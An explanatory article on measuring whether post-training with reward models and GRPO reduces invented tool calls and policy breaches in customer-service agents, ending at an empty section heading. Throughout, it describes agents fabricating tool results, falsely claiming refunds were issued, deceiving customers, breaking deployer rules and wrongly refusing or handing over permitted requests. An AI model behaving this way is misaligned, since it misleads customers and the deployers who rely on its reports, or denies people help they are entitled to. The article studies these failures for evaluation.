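# Whether training with reward models and GRPO reduces invented tool calls and out-of-policy outputs in deployed agents, and how to measure it

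## Tool-using agents, deployer policies and training from preferences

An AI agent is a language model that receives a request, then calls software tools and reads what they return in a loop until it can answer. Companies use agents for customer service, where a tool may look up an order or pay out money. The company that runs the agent, called the deployer, writes a deployer policy, which is a set of rules on what the agent may do, say and disclose.

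Deployers worry that an agent will invent something, for instance by calling a tool that does not exist or reporting a result that no tool returned. They also worry that it will break their policy, with or without inventing anything. One proposed remedy is post-training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after its initial training on text. In a popular version, the agent makes several attempts at each request, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) makes the better attempts more likely.

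### One refund, step by step

A tool is ordinary software that the model can request by name. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, includes issuing a refund for a lost order among its examples. The developer gives the model each tool's name, a description of it, and the arguments it takes. Suppose an online kitchenware shop gives its support agent four tools.

| Tool | What the agent supplies | What comes back |
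|---|---|---|
| `find_order` | an order number | items, price, payment method, delivery date |
| `read_policy` | a topic | the shop's written rule on that topic |
| `issue_refund` | an order number and an amount | a payment reference, or an error |
| `hand_over` | a short reason | a member of staff joins the conversation |

The rule on refunds is short: they end 30 days after delivery.

On 2 October, a customer writes that her kettle leaks and asks for a refund on order 4417. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, checks the calls and returns the results. It sends the model her message, the shop's instructions and the descriptions of the four tools. The model first outputs only a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments: `find_order(order_number="4417")`.

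The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation: one kettle, price 38.00, card payment, delivery on 12 September. The model then outputs `read_policy(topic="refunds")` and receives the text of the 30-day rule. Twenty days have passed since delivery, so the customer qualifies. The model next outputs `issue_refund(order_number="4417", amount=38.00)`, and the payment system returns a reference number. Only then does the model write to the customer, telling her that the shop has refunded 38.00 to her card and quoting the reference. A rollout is one complete attempt like this, including all its calls and its answer.

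The application, not the model, runs this software. Anthropic's equivalent guide for its Claude models, *How tool use works*, explains that the model emits a request, the application carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model receives each tool's description and results, but never its code. For order 4417, the agent therefore has only the customer's message, the shop's instructions and three results, and anything else it tells her about her order is a guess.

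The closest published counterpart to the kitchenware shop is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test environment with a simulated retailer. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the retailer's database, and a second language model plays the customer. The retail policy requires more than the shop's. The agent must verify the customer's identity, and before making any change it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It should transfer the customer to a person when, and only when, it cannot handle the request itself.

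### How the same agent fails

Suppose the customer asks where her parcel is. None of the four tools tracks parcels, yet the model outputs `track_parcel(order_number="4417")`. A harness that checks tool names against its list will reject the call, and the agent can still hand over to a person. The damage is greater when the model writes both the call and a plausible result as plain text, then tells the customer that her parcel is in Leeds. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) test for this behaviour in *The Reasoning Trap*. For each of 296 tools, they generated a query that only that tool could answer, then withheld the tool. One query is about the current time in a named village. Without a clock, the model should reply that it cannot find out. The test counts a failure when the model makes up a function and its output.

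A model can also call a real tool that doesn't suit the request. If the customer asks whether the shop stocks a larger kettle and the model calls `find_order`, the call passes the name check and returns a genuine result, but that result is irrelevant to her question. Yin and colleagues cover this case by leaving one irrelevant tool in the list, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Simple code can catch an unknown name or a missing argument, but judging whether a tool suits a request depends on meaning. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use another language model to make that judgment in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*.

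When the customer forgets her order number, the agent could ask for it, but instead the model invents one and calls `find_order(order_number="4400")`. If no such order exists, the call returns an error and does little harm, but if it does exist, the agent reads a stranger's record, and a check on names and formats won't detect the mistake. Yao and colleagues counted roughly one call with a non-existent identifier for every two retail tasks from GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. That count excludes guesses that matched a real record.

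An agent can also claim to have acted without making the necessary tool call. For example, it looks up the order, reads the rule, and tells the customer that her refund is on its way, but never runs `issue_refund`. Anthropic explains in its guide that a model can describe an action such as updating a record, but only a tool can perform it. Yao and colleagues would catch this failure because they compare the final database with the one correct outcome, and the refund would be missing. An invented claim is harder to find if it concerns something that should leave no trace in a database. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) contains a conversation in which a billing agent tells a customer that the dispute system automatically closes any charge once a refund posts, although nothing in the facts of the agent's policy supported that. The example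 comes from the paper's instructed condition, so it illustrates the fault but doesn't show how often agents commit it unprompted.

The agent did not have to break the 30-day rule in any of these cases. If the delivery date were 22 August, 41 days before the customer writes, the agent could break the rule without inventing anything. It would look up the right order, read the right rule, call `issue_refund` with the right amount and report the payment accurately. The shop could have programmed the tool to refuse late refunds, in which case the harness would have stopped the call. But deployers do not program every rule this way, and Yao and colleagues deliberately left some of theirs out of the code. A group of these rules is marked in their airline policy with the warning "The API does not check these for the agent", where the API is the interface through which the tools run.

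The shop's policy may also forbid a true statement. Suppose the kettle was a gift, and the shop does not tell recipients what a gift cost. If the recipient asks the price and the agent answers 38.00, the figure returned by `find_order`, the answer is correct but breaks the policy. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a live support agent for a bank's referral programme, which pays existing customers a bonus for inviting friends. One of the agent's errors was telling the invited friend how much the inviter would receive.

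A policy can require steps as well as forbid acts. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) accordingly divides the failures of customer-service agents into two kinds. Either the agent grants a change that the customer is not entitled to, or it skips identification or confirmation before making a change that is otherwise allowed. Skipped steps are easy to miss because the outcome looks right. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in their test can violate the policy by returning an item without the customer's explicit confirmation and still earn full marks.

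### Invention and breach are separate faults

An invented tool call is a call to a tool that does not exist or does not fit the request, a call with made-up arguments, or a claimed call or result that never occurred. Researchers mostly call this "tool hallucination", but their definitions differ. Xu and colleagues, for example, include formatting errors and needless repeats of an identical call. An out-of-policy output is an action or answer that breaks the deployer's policy. An output can have either fault, both or neither. Evaluators find invented calls by comparing the agent's output with the request, the tool list and the tool results, and find policy breaches by comparing it with the written rules.

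| | Within the policy | Against the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the request and the tools | A refund on day 20, with an accurate report | A refund on day 41, or the price of a gift told to its recipient |
| Invented | "Your parcel is in Leeds" | A refund on day 41 under a loyalty extension that the shop does not have |

Many policies forbid invention outright, so every invention is also a breach. The retail policy of Yao and colleagues, for example, tells the agent not to make up information or procedures. Under such a rule, the two categories can be kept separate only by convention, with invented facts counted as inventions and "breach" reserved for violations of the deployer's other rules. An audit prompt in *MemComposer* (2026), a paper on training the memory of agents, makes a similar distinction. One label covers false statements to the customer, such as calling an order delivered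 when the record lists it as pending. Another covers refunds, discounts and exceptions that the customer had not asked for or that the policy does not allow.

Policy violations and invention often occur in the same answer. Stoianov and colleagues used a language model to check text answers from a version of their agent trained by imitation. It flagged 12.2% for policy violations and 10.2% for distorting the evidence. Only 13.6% received any flag, so at least 8.8% received both. Their reported "hallucination rate" is the combined 13.6%, so readers who take the name literally would mistake many policy violations for invention.

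An agent could avoid both faults by passing every customer to a person. It would never misstate an order or pay a late refund, but it would be useless. Abstention, which covers declining a request, asking a question and handing over, is the right response when the tools or the rules allow no other. Xu and colleagues similarly rank a correct tool call first, a request for clarification or a change of tool second, and a hallucinated call last. In the shop, an agent that asks for the missing order number has done well. Handing over the customer with the leaking kettle on day 20 fails her, but counting inventions and breaches won't detect that failure.

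### What the training consists of

Post-training changes the model itself, whereas new instructions or a stricter harness do not. It requires data to learn from, a standard for telling good attempts from bad, and a procedure that adjusts the model. People in the field often use terms that mix these parts, which causes a lot of confusion about "training with reward models and GRPO".

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest procedure. It trains the model to imitate example conversations, which the shop could collect from its human staff or from a stronger model. Because the examples are also the standard the model is trained to match, it can learn to copy claims it has no way to check. A member of staff can open the courier's website, so when she writes "your parcel left the depot this morning" she is reporting what she saw. An agent without that access would learn to write the same sentence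 without looking. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from the replies of human operators and found that about a quarter lacked full support in the documents and records open to their agent. Most of these claims were probably true, but they were still bad examples for an agent that couldn't fully verify them.

A preference pair consists of two responses to one request, with a label for the better one. For the customer who writes on day 41, one response explains the rule and declines, the other gives the refund, and the shop's reviewer labels the refusal as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on such pairs, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. It needs neither a separate scorer nor new attempts during training. Xu and colleagues first use SFT to teach the model how to ask the user or change tools, then use DPO on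 pairs of tool calls.

The same pairs can instead be used to train a reward model, which learns to give any response a numerical score. These scores provide a standard for judging the agent's responses, but they do not change the agent by themselves. Two common substitutes for a reward model are a judge and a verifiable reward. A judge is a language model prompted to score or flag responses against written criteria, without being trained for that purpose. A verifiable reward is a score that code computes, for example by checking that the tool name is on the list or that the database ends in the right state.

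The choice among the three matters a great deal for the shop because they don't all catch the same failures. If the agent announces a refund and never issues it, a few lines of code will find that no payment exists. A judge will probably catch this too, if it is given the tool results along with the answer. A reward model depends on what its labellers saw. If they compared only the final messages, they may well have preferred a warm and confident announcement, and the reward model will then give high scores to the false announcements the shop wants to remove. Code is little help, however, in judging whether the agent explained a refusal kindly, or whether an angry customer should have reached a person sooner.

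GRPO, like SFT and DPO, is a way to adjust the model. It samples several attempts at one request, gets a score for each, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Out of eight attempts at the day-41 request, five might refuse and three might pay. If the refusals score higher, training makes refusals more likely. The standard for a good answer comes entirely from the scorer, which may be a reward model, a judge, code or some mixture.

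The word "policy" has a separate meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that includes GRPO. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, uses it for the model being trained. Data are on-policy when that model produced them and off-policy when a different model did. The shop staff's conversations are also off-policy for the agent, even if they follow every company rule. A late refund by the agent, sampled during a GRPO run, is on-policy data, but it is an out-of-policy output because it breaks the shop's rules.

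### Three questions in one

The question of whether training with reward models and GRPO reduces invented tool calls and out-of-policy outputs combines three separate questions, and it is easy to mistake a result on one for a result on another.

To test whether any kind of post-training reduces these failures, one compares a model before and after training, with the same tools, instructions and harness. Post-training does not always reduce them. When Yin and colleagues applied GRPO to tool-use tasks, the model got better at the tasks, but the share of responses that invented a tool when none was available rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. That run rewarded success with tools. In their experiments, DPO reduced invention but also made the model less useful.

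Stoianov and colleagues report that the share of text answers flagged for invention or rule-breaking fell from 68.6% in the original model to 13.6% after SFT and 8.6% after GRPO. Imitation was therefore enough to achieve most of the improvement. The remaining five percentage points can't be credited to the GRPO algorithm alone, because the SFT model imitated conversations from a stronger model while the GRPO model learned from a reward built on verified operator claims. A clean comparison of GRPO with imitation or DPO would keep the requests and the standard of a good answer the same and change only the training procedure.

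Neither of the two successes above shows whether a reward model learned from preferences adds anything to rules and judges. Stoianov and colleagues used GRPO with a reward based on a judge's checks of claims and on penalties for broken rules. Yin and colleagues reduced invention with DPO, which uses preferences but has no separate reward model. One could test this by running GRPO twice on the same requests, once with rules and judges alone and once with a learned reward model added, and counting inventions and breaches separately in each run.

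## Counting invented tool calls and out-of-policy outputs

To compare an agent before and after training, a team must count failures the same way both times. This means deciding beforehand which outputs are failures, who or what will look for them, and which total to divide the count by. If any of these changes between the two measurements, the team can mistake the resulting difference in the failure rate for an effect of the training.

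### What code can find and what needs a reader

The evidence is the log of each rollout, which holds the customer's messages, every call the model made, every tool result, the answer, and the state of the database before and after. Code can find some failures by comparing these records, but a judge or a person has to read them to find the others.

| Failure at the shop | Who or what can find it |
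|---|---|
| A call to `track_parcel`, which does not exist | Code, from the list of tools |
| A refund request without an amount | Code, from the list of required arguments |
| An order number that nobody supplied | Code, by searching earlier messages and results |
| "Your refund is on its way", with no payment | A judge to spot the claim, then code to check the log |
| A refund on day 41 | Code, from the dates in the database |
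| A call to `find_order` for a question about stock | A judge or a person |
| "Your parcel is in Leeds" | A judge or a person, with the tool results at hand |
| A gift's price told to its recipient | A judge or a person, with the policy at hand |

The harness already has the list of tools and their arguments, so counting calls to `track_parcel` is easy. The shop has to make sure the harness records the calls it rejects, since these never reach the customer or the database. It must also decide where to count them. In Stoianov and colleagues' bank agent, the harness answers an unknown offer number with a hint, and a second rejection in a row ends the run. Such a run has no answer, so they count it in a separate error rate, not in their hallucination rate.

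Code can also trace an argument to its origin. If `find_order` receives 4400, and that number appears in no customer message or earlier result, the model probably made it up. The comparison has to ignore harmless differences in format, though. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) matched an airline agent's calls against reference calls. Equivalent calls could list their fields in a different order, or one could store a number as text and the other as a numeral. The paper reports that converting both to a standard form before comparing them eliminated 23.5% of false positives. Calculated amounts are harder to trace, because a half refund of 19.00 on a 38.00 kettle is legitimate even though the figure appears nowhere in the log.

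A database query can count forbidden changes if the rule depends only on stored facts. For the shop's 30-day rule, the query lists every refund paid more than 30 days after delivery. This also works on live traffic, where nobody has written down the correct outcome of each conversation.

False statements need more care, because an answer can be wrong even when every fact in it appears in the log. *Phantom Merge* (2026) documents agents that choose one item and describe another. Suppose a customer has ordered a kettle and a toaster, and the agent refunds the kettle but quotes the toaster's delivery date. A search for figures missing from the log would miss this error, because the toaster's date is in the log. The annotators therefore first identified the item the agent had committed to, then compared each claim with the results for that item and for the others. They also chose 2,000 shopping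 conversations that emphasized requests involving several items, so the failure rates can't be generalized to all shopping agents.

### Tests that withhold the right tool

Most customers ask for something that one of the agent's tools can do, so ordinary traffic provides little evidence of what the agent does when no tool fits. Researchers have therefore built tests that create this situation.

In SimpleToolHalluBench, Yin and colleagues withhold the tool that each query needs. They started with 349 tools from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write two queries for each. One query names the tool, for example by asking the agent to use `get_restaurant_address` to find a restaurant, and the agent receives no tools. The other describes a need without naming a tool, such as finding an occupancy rate, and the agent receives one irrelevant tool. Two annotators, with a third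 to settle disagreements, removed queries that a model could partly answer from memory, leaving 296 tools with two queries each. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, passes an agent that says the tool is missing and fails one that claims to have the tool, uses it, creates a substitute or simply answers the question.

The two query sets can give very different rates for the same model. The standard version of Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, failed 1.0% of the queries with no tool and 15.5% of those with an irrelevant tool. The 1.0% rate represents three failures in 296 queries, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.9%. The no-tool set is therefore of little use for showing improvement in a model that already fails so rarely.

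No query in SimpleToolHalluBench has a right answer that uses a tool, so an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The test also covers only a single step, whereas the shop's agent may go wrong on its fourth call. Yin and colleagues inspected a subset of the judge's verdicts and found most sound, but they give no error rate. The judge's instructions for the irrelevant-tool set also describe each query as explicitly asking for a tool, even though those queries were designed not to do so.

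Xu and colleagues cast a wider net. They divide what they call tool hallucination into four subtypes:

- **Type:** the model calls a tool that doesn't exist or has nothing to do with the task.
- **Timing:** it repeats an identical call that has already returned the same result.
- **Format:** it produces invalid structure, wrong argument names or wrong data types, or leaves out a required argument.
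- **Content:** it makes up the value of an argument.

Code detects the format errors, while GPT-4o judges whether a tool is relevant and whether an argument is genuine. Human assessors put the accuracy of those judgments at 92.7%, but that figure doesn't show whether the judge tends to miss faults or to flag sound calls. One criterion counts an argument as invented if it lacks a clear basis in the user's query. Applied literally at the shop, it would wrongly flag the 38.00 in the kettle refund, which came from `find_order`.

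Xu and colleagues' test set, RelyToolBench, has 958 tasks. In 348 of them the agent has what it needs, in 262 a necessary detail is missing, and in 348 the tools don't match the task. Because some tasks are solvable, an agent can't do well by refusing everything. Xu and colleagues also report a "reliable pass rate", which excludes apparent successes that depended on a hallucinated call. For a version of Llama 3.1 without their reliability training, the ordinary pass rate was 82.6% and the reliable one 65.3%, so about a fifth of its apparent successes depended on a hallucinated call.

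*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the best-known public ranking of tool use, also contains tests of this kind. In its irrelevance tests, none of the available functions fits the request, so the model should not call any of them. Checking that the model made no call is easy and objective, but this check alone would pass a model that makes no call and invents an answer such as "Your parcel is in Leeds".

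Berkeley's package page lists four versions of the leaderboard. The first covered simple, parallel and multiple function calls, and later ones added data from companies, multi-turn conversations, and tasks with web search and memory. Version 4 dates from July 2025 and was still the listed version in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, which gives irrelevance 10% of the overall score and the web-search and memory tasks 40%. A model could gain 5 points on those tasks, lose 20 on irrelevance and keep the same overall score. The multi-turn score can also mislead. It rose from 13.6 to 23.5 in the training run by Yin and colleagues that made invented tool calls far more common. Only the irrelevance score is informative for the shop's purpose. Copies of the test can also differ. UK Government BEIS's *BFCL*, a version for a British testing library, switched its data source in February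 2026 because the copy on Hugging Face, a public host for datasets, had fallen behind the official one.

### Tests that compare the final database

Unlike the tests above, τ-bench covers compliance with a company's rules, because each task comes with a policy and a correct final state of the database. The original version, by Yao and colleagues, had 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Its successor, τ²-bench (2025), added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools. It can require certain statements to be true as well as the right final state. The current release, τ³-bench, dates from 18 March 2026, according to Barres, a co-author. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in four domains, including banking, the newest.

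Comparing final states is objective only if the answer key is right, and many of the keys were wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, part of a university leaderboard for agents, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some tasks are ambiguous or refer to dates that have passed. In others, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the key contradicts the policy, for example by cancelling flights that the policy forbids the agent to cancel. An agent that follows the policy on those tasks fails, and training against the faulty key would teach it to break the policy. *PolicyBank* (2026) deliberately uses these contradictions to test whether an agent can learn how a flawed written policy differs from what the company actually wants, which it takes the key to represent.

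Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, included many corrections from outside contributors in τ³-bench. The release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) had independently found that seven of the 50 had more than one defensible answer, and all seven were among those changed. The paper's analysis suggests that the repair is incomplete. Two tasks depend on the same policy clause, but under the answer key a workaround is allowed in one and not in the other. The maintainers settled each case through the instructions to the simulated customer and left the clause ambiguous.

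Even with a correct answer key, the results may not show what the shop wants to know. Kang and colleagues sort the tasks by whether the agent must refuse a forbidden change or make a permitted one.

| Domain | Must refuse | Must make a permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 24 | 26 |
| Retail | 7 | 107 |
| Telecom | 43 | 71 |

A good overall score in retail is thus almost no evidence that an agent refuses forbidden changes. In the airline domain, by contrast, an agent that never changed anything could leave the database correct in nearly half the tasks. *ReIn* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, excluded tasks whose reference actions leave the database unchanged, tasks that end with a transfer to a person, and some tasks that had no reference answer. It kept 27 of 50 airline tasks and 71 of 115 retail tasks. That subset suits the study's purpose, but it omits the tasks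 that matter most for measuring policy breaches.

All this makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. The shop should record the exact version and list of tasks, and run the untrained agent itself instead of copying its score from a leaderboard. It should also check that no test task appears in the agent's examples. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed one agent's results from its leaderboard because of such an overlap, according to its *TAU-bench Airline* page.

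### Rates per call, per answer and per conversation

After counting the failures, the shop must choose what to divide them by. Suppose it tests the agent on the same 100 conversations before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 400 | 150 |
| Invented calls | 20 | 12 |
| Conversations with an invented call | 10 | 12 |
| Conversations that end in an answer; the rest go to staff | 80 | 40 |
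| Answers with a false statement | 8 | 6 |

The number of invented calls fell from 20 to 12, but their share of all calls rose from 5% to 8% because the agent now makes far fewer calls. The share of conversations with an invented call also rose, from 10% to 12%. The count still fell because the agent used to try several made-up order numbers on the same customer and now stops after one. The share of answers with a false statement rose from 10% to 15%, while the share of conversations with one fell from 8% to 6%. The shop could report either success or failure by choosing among these correct figures, so it should choose its main measure before training. The rate per conversation is usually the best choice because it describes what happens to customers, while the rate per call is more useful to an engineer looking for the cause.

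The measured rate also depends on how results are averaged. Xu and colleagues calculate the share of hallucinated calls within each task and then average over tasks. If one task has a single call, which is invented, and another has ten calls, one of which is invented, the average is 55%. Pooling the eleven calls gives 18%. Their formula also assigns a rate of zero to a task with no calls, so an agent can improve its score by making no calls.

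The choice of denominator matters in the published comparison closest to the shop's case. Stoianov and colleagues report that 13.6% of text answers were flagged after imitation and 8.6% after GRPO. But the imitation agent answered in text in only 60.2% of test conversations, against 88.9% for the GRPO agent. Multiplying the figures gives a flagged answer in about 8.2% of conversations for imitation and 7.6% for GRPO, so the five-point gap nearly disappears. Customers did, however, receive an unflagged text answer more often with the GRPO agent, in about 81% of conversations against 52% with the imitation agent. On this reading, most of the benefit came from answering more people at about the same risk per conversation.

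The kitchenware shop's agent instead sent 60 of 100 customers to staff. If its tools and policy allowed it to help 75 of the 100, it wrongly turned away at least 35 of those 75, a wrongful refusal rate of at least 47%. Counts of invented tool calls and policy breaches miss these refusals, so each failure rate should be reported with three others: how often the agent abstains, how often it refuses a request it could have met, and how often it completes the task correctly.

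Counting only forbidden changes can make a guard look like an improvement even when the agent completes fewer permitted ones. In Kang and colleagues' airline tests, ToolGuard, a program that checks an agent's calls against the policy, raised success from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks that require a refusal. But success fell from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks that require a permitted change.

Stoianov and colleagues report several such companion measures, including the share of conversations that end in an answer, a question, a transfer or an exit. They also have a second judge check whether the outcome meets the customer's need, which penalises needless questions and ignored requests for a person. They acknowledge that they didn't check clarifying questions for false assumptions, so if an agent asked a customer with one order "Which of your two orders is late?", the mistake wouldn't be counted.

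### Success in every attempt

An agent that handles a refund correctly today may get an identical request wrong tomorrow. An average success rate does not distinguish occasional failures on every task from consistent failure on a few. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this consistency. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks, so pass^1 is the ordinary success rate.

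To estimate it, evaluators run each task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), averaged over tasks

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose the agent succeeds in three of four attempts at the kettle refund. Its pass^1 on that task is 3/4. Of the six possible pairs of attempts, three contain only successes, so pass^2 is 1/2. Because one of the four attempts failed, pass^4 is zero.

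If an agent had an 80% chance of success on every task, its pass^4 would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If it always succeeded on 80% of the tasks and always failed on the rest, pass^4 would be 80%. GPT-5.4 fell between the two in the retail tests by Kang and colleagues, with a pass^1 of 80.0% and a pass^4 of 59.6%.

The choice of k can reverse a comparison. ToolGuard lowered overall airline success on a single attempt (pass^1) from 64.0% to 57.5% because it blocked so many permitted changes. It raised pass^4 from 46.0% to 52.0% because its effects were consistent and the unguarded agent rarely completed the permitted changes four times in a row. Pass^1 is more useful to a company that wants to know how likely the agent is to handle the next customer's request correctly, and pass^4 is more useful to one that wants to know which requests it can safely leave to the agent.

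Small task sets limit the precision of both. With 50 tasks and four attempts at each, pass^4 can change only in steps of two percentage points. Modecrua and colleagues describe this design and report a pass^4 of 53.0% for their best airline agent. Because 53 is not a multiple of two, the figure presumably averages more than one evaluation.

Serious breaches can still be too common when pass^k is high. If 2% of conversations contain a forbidden refund and conversations are independent, the chance of at least one forbidden refund in 100 conversations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. For such failures, the shop needs to measure the rate and set a limit it's prepared to accept.

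### Checking the judge against people

When a judge identifies the failures, its mistakes affect the measured failure rate. Evaluators estimate these mistakes by having people review a sample of the same answers. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that people confirm. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the errors people found that the judge also flagged. Specificity is the share of sound answers that the judge left unflagged. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between the judge and people, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

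Stoianov and colleagues, who work at the company T-Tech, developed their judge on 660 answers and then tested it, without further changes, on another 1,025. Three quality reviewers read each answer, with up to two more if they disagreed, and an answer counted as wrong if at least one reviewer flagged it. The judge achieved a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.74 and a kappa of 0.378. It disagreed with the reviewers on 291 answers. Together these numbers determine the full table, up to rounding:

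| | Reviewers flagged an error | Reviewers flagged none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged an error | 523 | 107 | 630 |
| Judge flagged none | 184 | 211 | 395 |
| Total | 707 | 318 | 1,025 |

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 734 answers, or 72%. Kappa is only 0.378 because each flagged well over half the answers, and two such raters would agree 54% of the time by chance. The paper doesn't report the judge's specificity, but its table shows that the judge cleared only 211 of the 318 answers that the reviewers found sound, a specificity of about 0.66.

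Stoianov and colleagues checked all 291 disagreements between the judge and the reviewers by hand and found errors on both sides. In 40 cases, the judge had correctly noticed that the agent left out required information, which the reviewers had missed. In 70, the reviewers had blamed the agent for currency symbols that their own annotation software had garbled. In another 67, the agent had added information that its evidence did not support, but the reviewers considered the additions harmless. The judge had missed a real error in 103 cases, and the remaining 11 were of other kinds. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the reviewers could consult full customer records, while the judge saw only what the agent had seen.

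Changing the 110 labels in the two groups where the reviewers were mistaken raises kappa from 0.378 to 0.619. This supports the judge, but the method favours it, because an audit that changes labels only where the judge and reviewers disagree can only raise their agreement. The reported audit did not cover the 211 answers that both had cleared, some of which may also contain errors.

### Correcting a measured rate

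There is a standard way to correct a flag rate for a judge's errors, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests and call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The judge flags a wrong answer with a probability equal to its sensitivity and a sound answer with a probability of one minus its specificity. So:

flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

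true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.66, the judge would flag 34% of a perfect agent's answers, but it flagged only 8.6% of the GRPO agent's. The formula gives an error rate of (0.086 + 0.66 − 1) ÷ (0.74 + 0.66 − 1), or about −0.6, which is impossible. The imitation agent's 13.6% also gives a negative rate.

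Correcting the reviewers' mistakes changes 110 labels and raises specificity only to about 0.81, so the judge would still flag 19% of a perfect agent's answers. The correction gives a possible result only if the 67 unsupported but harmless additions also count as errors, as they do under the judge's own criteria. The table then has no false flags, sensitivity is about 0.85, and the corrected rate for the GRPO agent is about 10%.

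More likely, sensitivity and specificity depend on the answers as well as on the judge. At least one reviewer had flagged 69% of the calibration answers, so many of the sound ones may also have been borderline. The GRPO agent's answers must be easier to clear. If fewer than one in ten of them is wrong, the judge's specificity on them must be at least 0.90, because a lower specificity would have produced more flags than the judge raised. The flag count doesn't set a similar minimum for sensitivity. Training may have removed the errors that the judge detects and left the ones it misses. That risk is greater here because the same model, GPT-5.5, also scored the attempts during training.

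The shop should therefore calibrate its judge separately on the answers of each agent it compares, and should have people review unflagged answers as well as flagged ones. It can then do without the formula above:

true rate = (flagged share × share of flags that people confirm) + (unflagged share × share of unflagged answers with an error)

Suppose the judge flags 8.6% of answers, and reviewers confirm 80% of the flags and find an error in 5% of a random sample of the unflagged answers. The true error rate is then 6.9% + 4.6%, or about 11.5%, and the judge missed two-fifths of the errors. Estimating the 5% figure to within three percentage points requires reviewing about 200 unflagged answers.

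An imperfect judge is less of a problem when comparing two agents, as long as its error rates are the same for both. The measured difference then equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the judge's errors shrink the gap but don't reverse it. If the judge is more lenient towards one agent's style or kind of mistake, the measured gap can be too large or favor the wrong agent.

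### How many answers a comparison needs

Even with a perfect judge, two samples from the same agent will differ by chance. To tell a true failure rate p₁ from another rate p₂, the number of independent answers needed from each agent is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of declaring a difference where none exists at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real one, called the power, at 80%. For rates of 13.6% and 8.6%, the result is about 615 answers per agent. Rarer failures need far more answers, about 4,700 per agent to tell 1% from 0.5%. If the shop sees no forbidden refund in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

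A confidence interval shows how much a finished test has established. For the difference between two independent samples, its half-width is:

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

Stoianov and colleagues tested the agents on 500 conversations, in which the imitation agent gave about 301 text answers and the GRPO agent about 445. If these answers are treated as independent samples from a single run, the difference between the agents is 5 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.3 to 9.7. The data favour GRPO, but its advantage could be negligible or very large.

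The shop needs fewer requests if it gives both agents the same ones. Requests vary a lot in difficulty, and a paired comparison removes that variation because only the requests on which the agents differ count as evidence. Suppose one agent fails on 13.6% of requests, the other fails on 8.6%, and both fail on the same 6%. They differ on 10.2% of requests, so about 310 requests are enough instead of 615.

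Stoianov and colleagues used pairing to test whether GPT-5.5 invents less when it criticises its own draft before answering. The flag rate fell from 17.5% to 15.8%, with a paired interval of 0.6 to 3.3 points for the reduction. Treating the same answers as two independent samples would give an interval of roughly three points either side of 1.7, which includes zero. Pairing needs an outcome from both agents on every request. If one agent answers and the other hands over, a per-answer rate has no pair to compare, which is another reason to count per conversation.

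The formulas assume that each answer is a separate piece of evidence. Answers within one conversation aren't, because an agent that has misread the order number is likely to repeat the mistake in its next message. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per conversation, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five answers per conversation and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the 615 answers become about 1,350, from 270 conversations. A practical alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole conversations at random with replacement, recalculates the difference each time, and takes the interval from the spread of those differences. If the same customer may write more than once, the shop should draw customers instead of conversations.

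The same calculation applies to repeated runs of the same requests. If the shop puts 500 requests to its agent three times and ρ between the attempts is 0.5, the factor is 2, so the 1,500 results carry about as much information as 750 independent ones. More runs reduce the noise from sampling the model's answers, but they add no new kinds of request. For an airline test with 50 tasks and four attempts at each, a success rate of 64% has a margin of about 7 points if all 200 results are independent and 13 if attempts at the same task always agree. The actual margin is between the two, so a gain of three points on such a test is weak evidence of improvement.

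None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. A second run with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different agent, perhaps with a different failure rate. To measure how reliably the method works, the shop would have to train several agents and treat each as one observation.

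## Turning a deployer's policy into a reward

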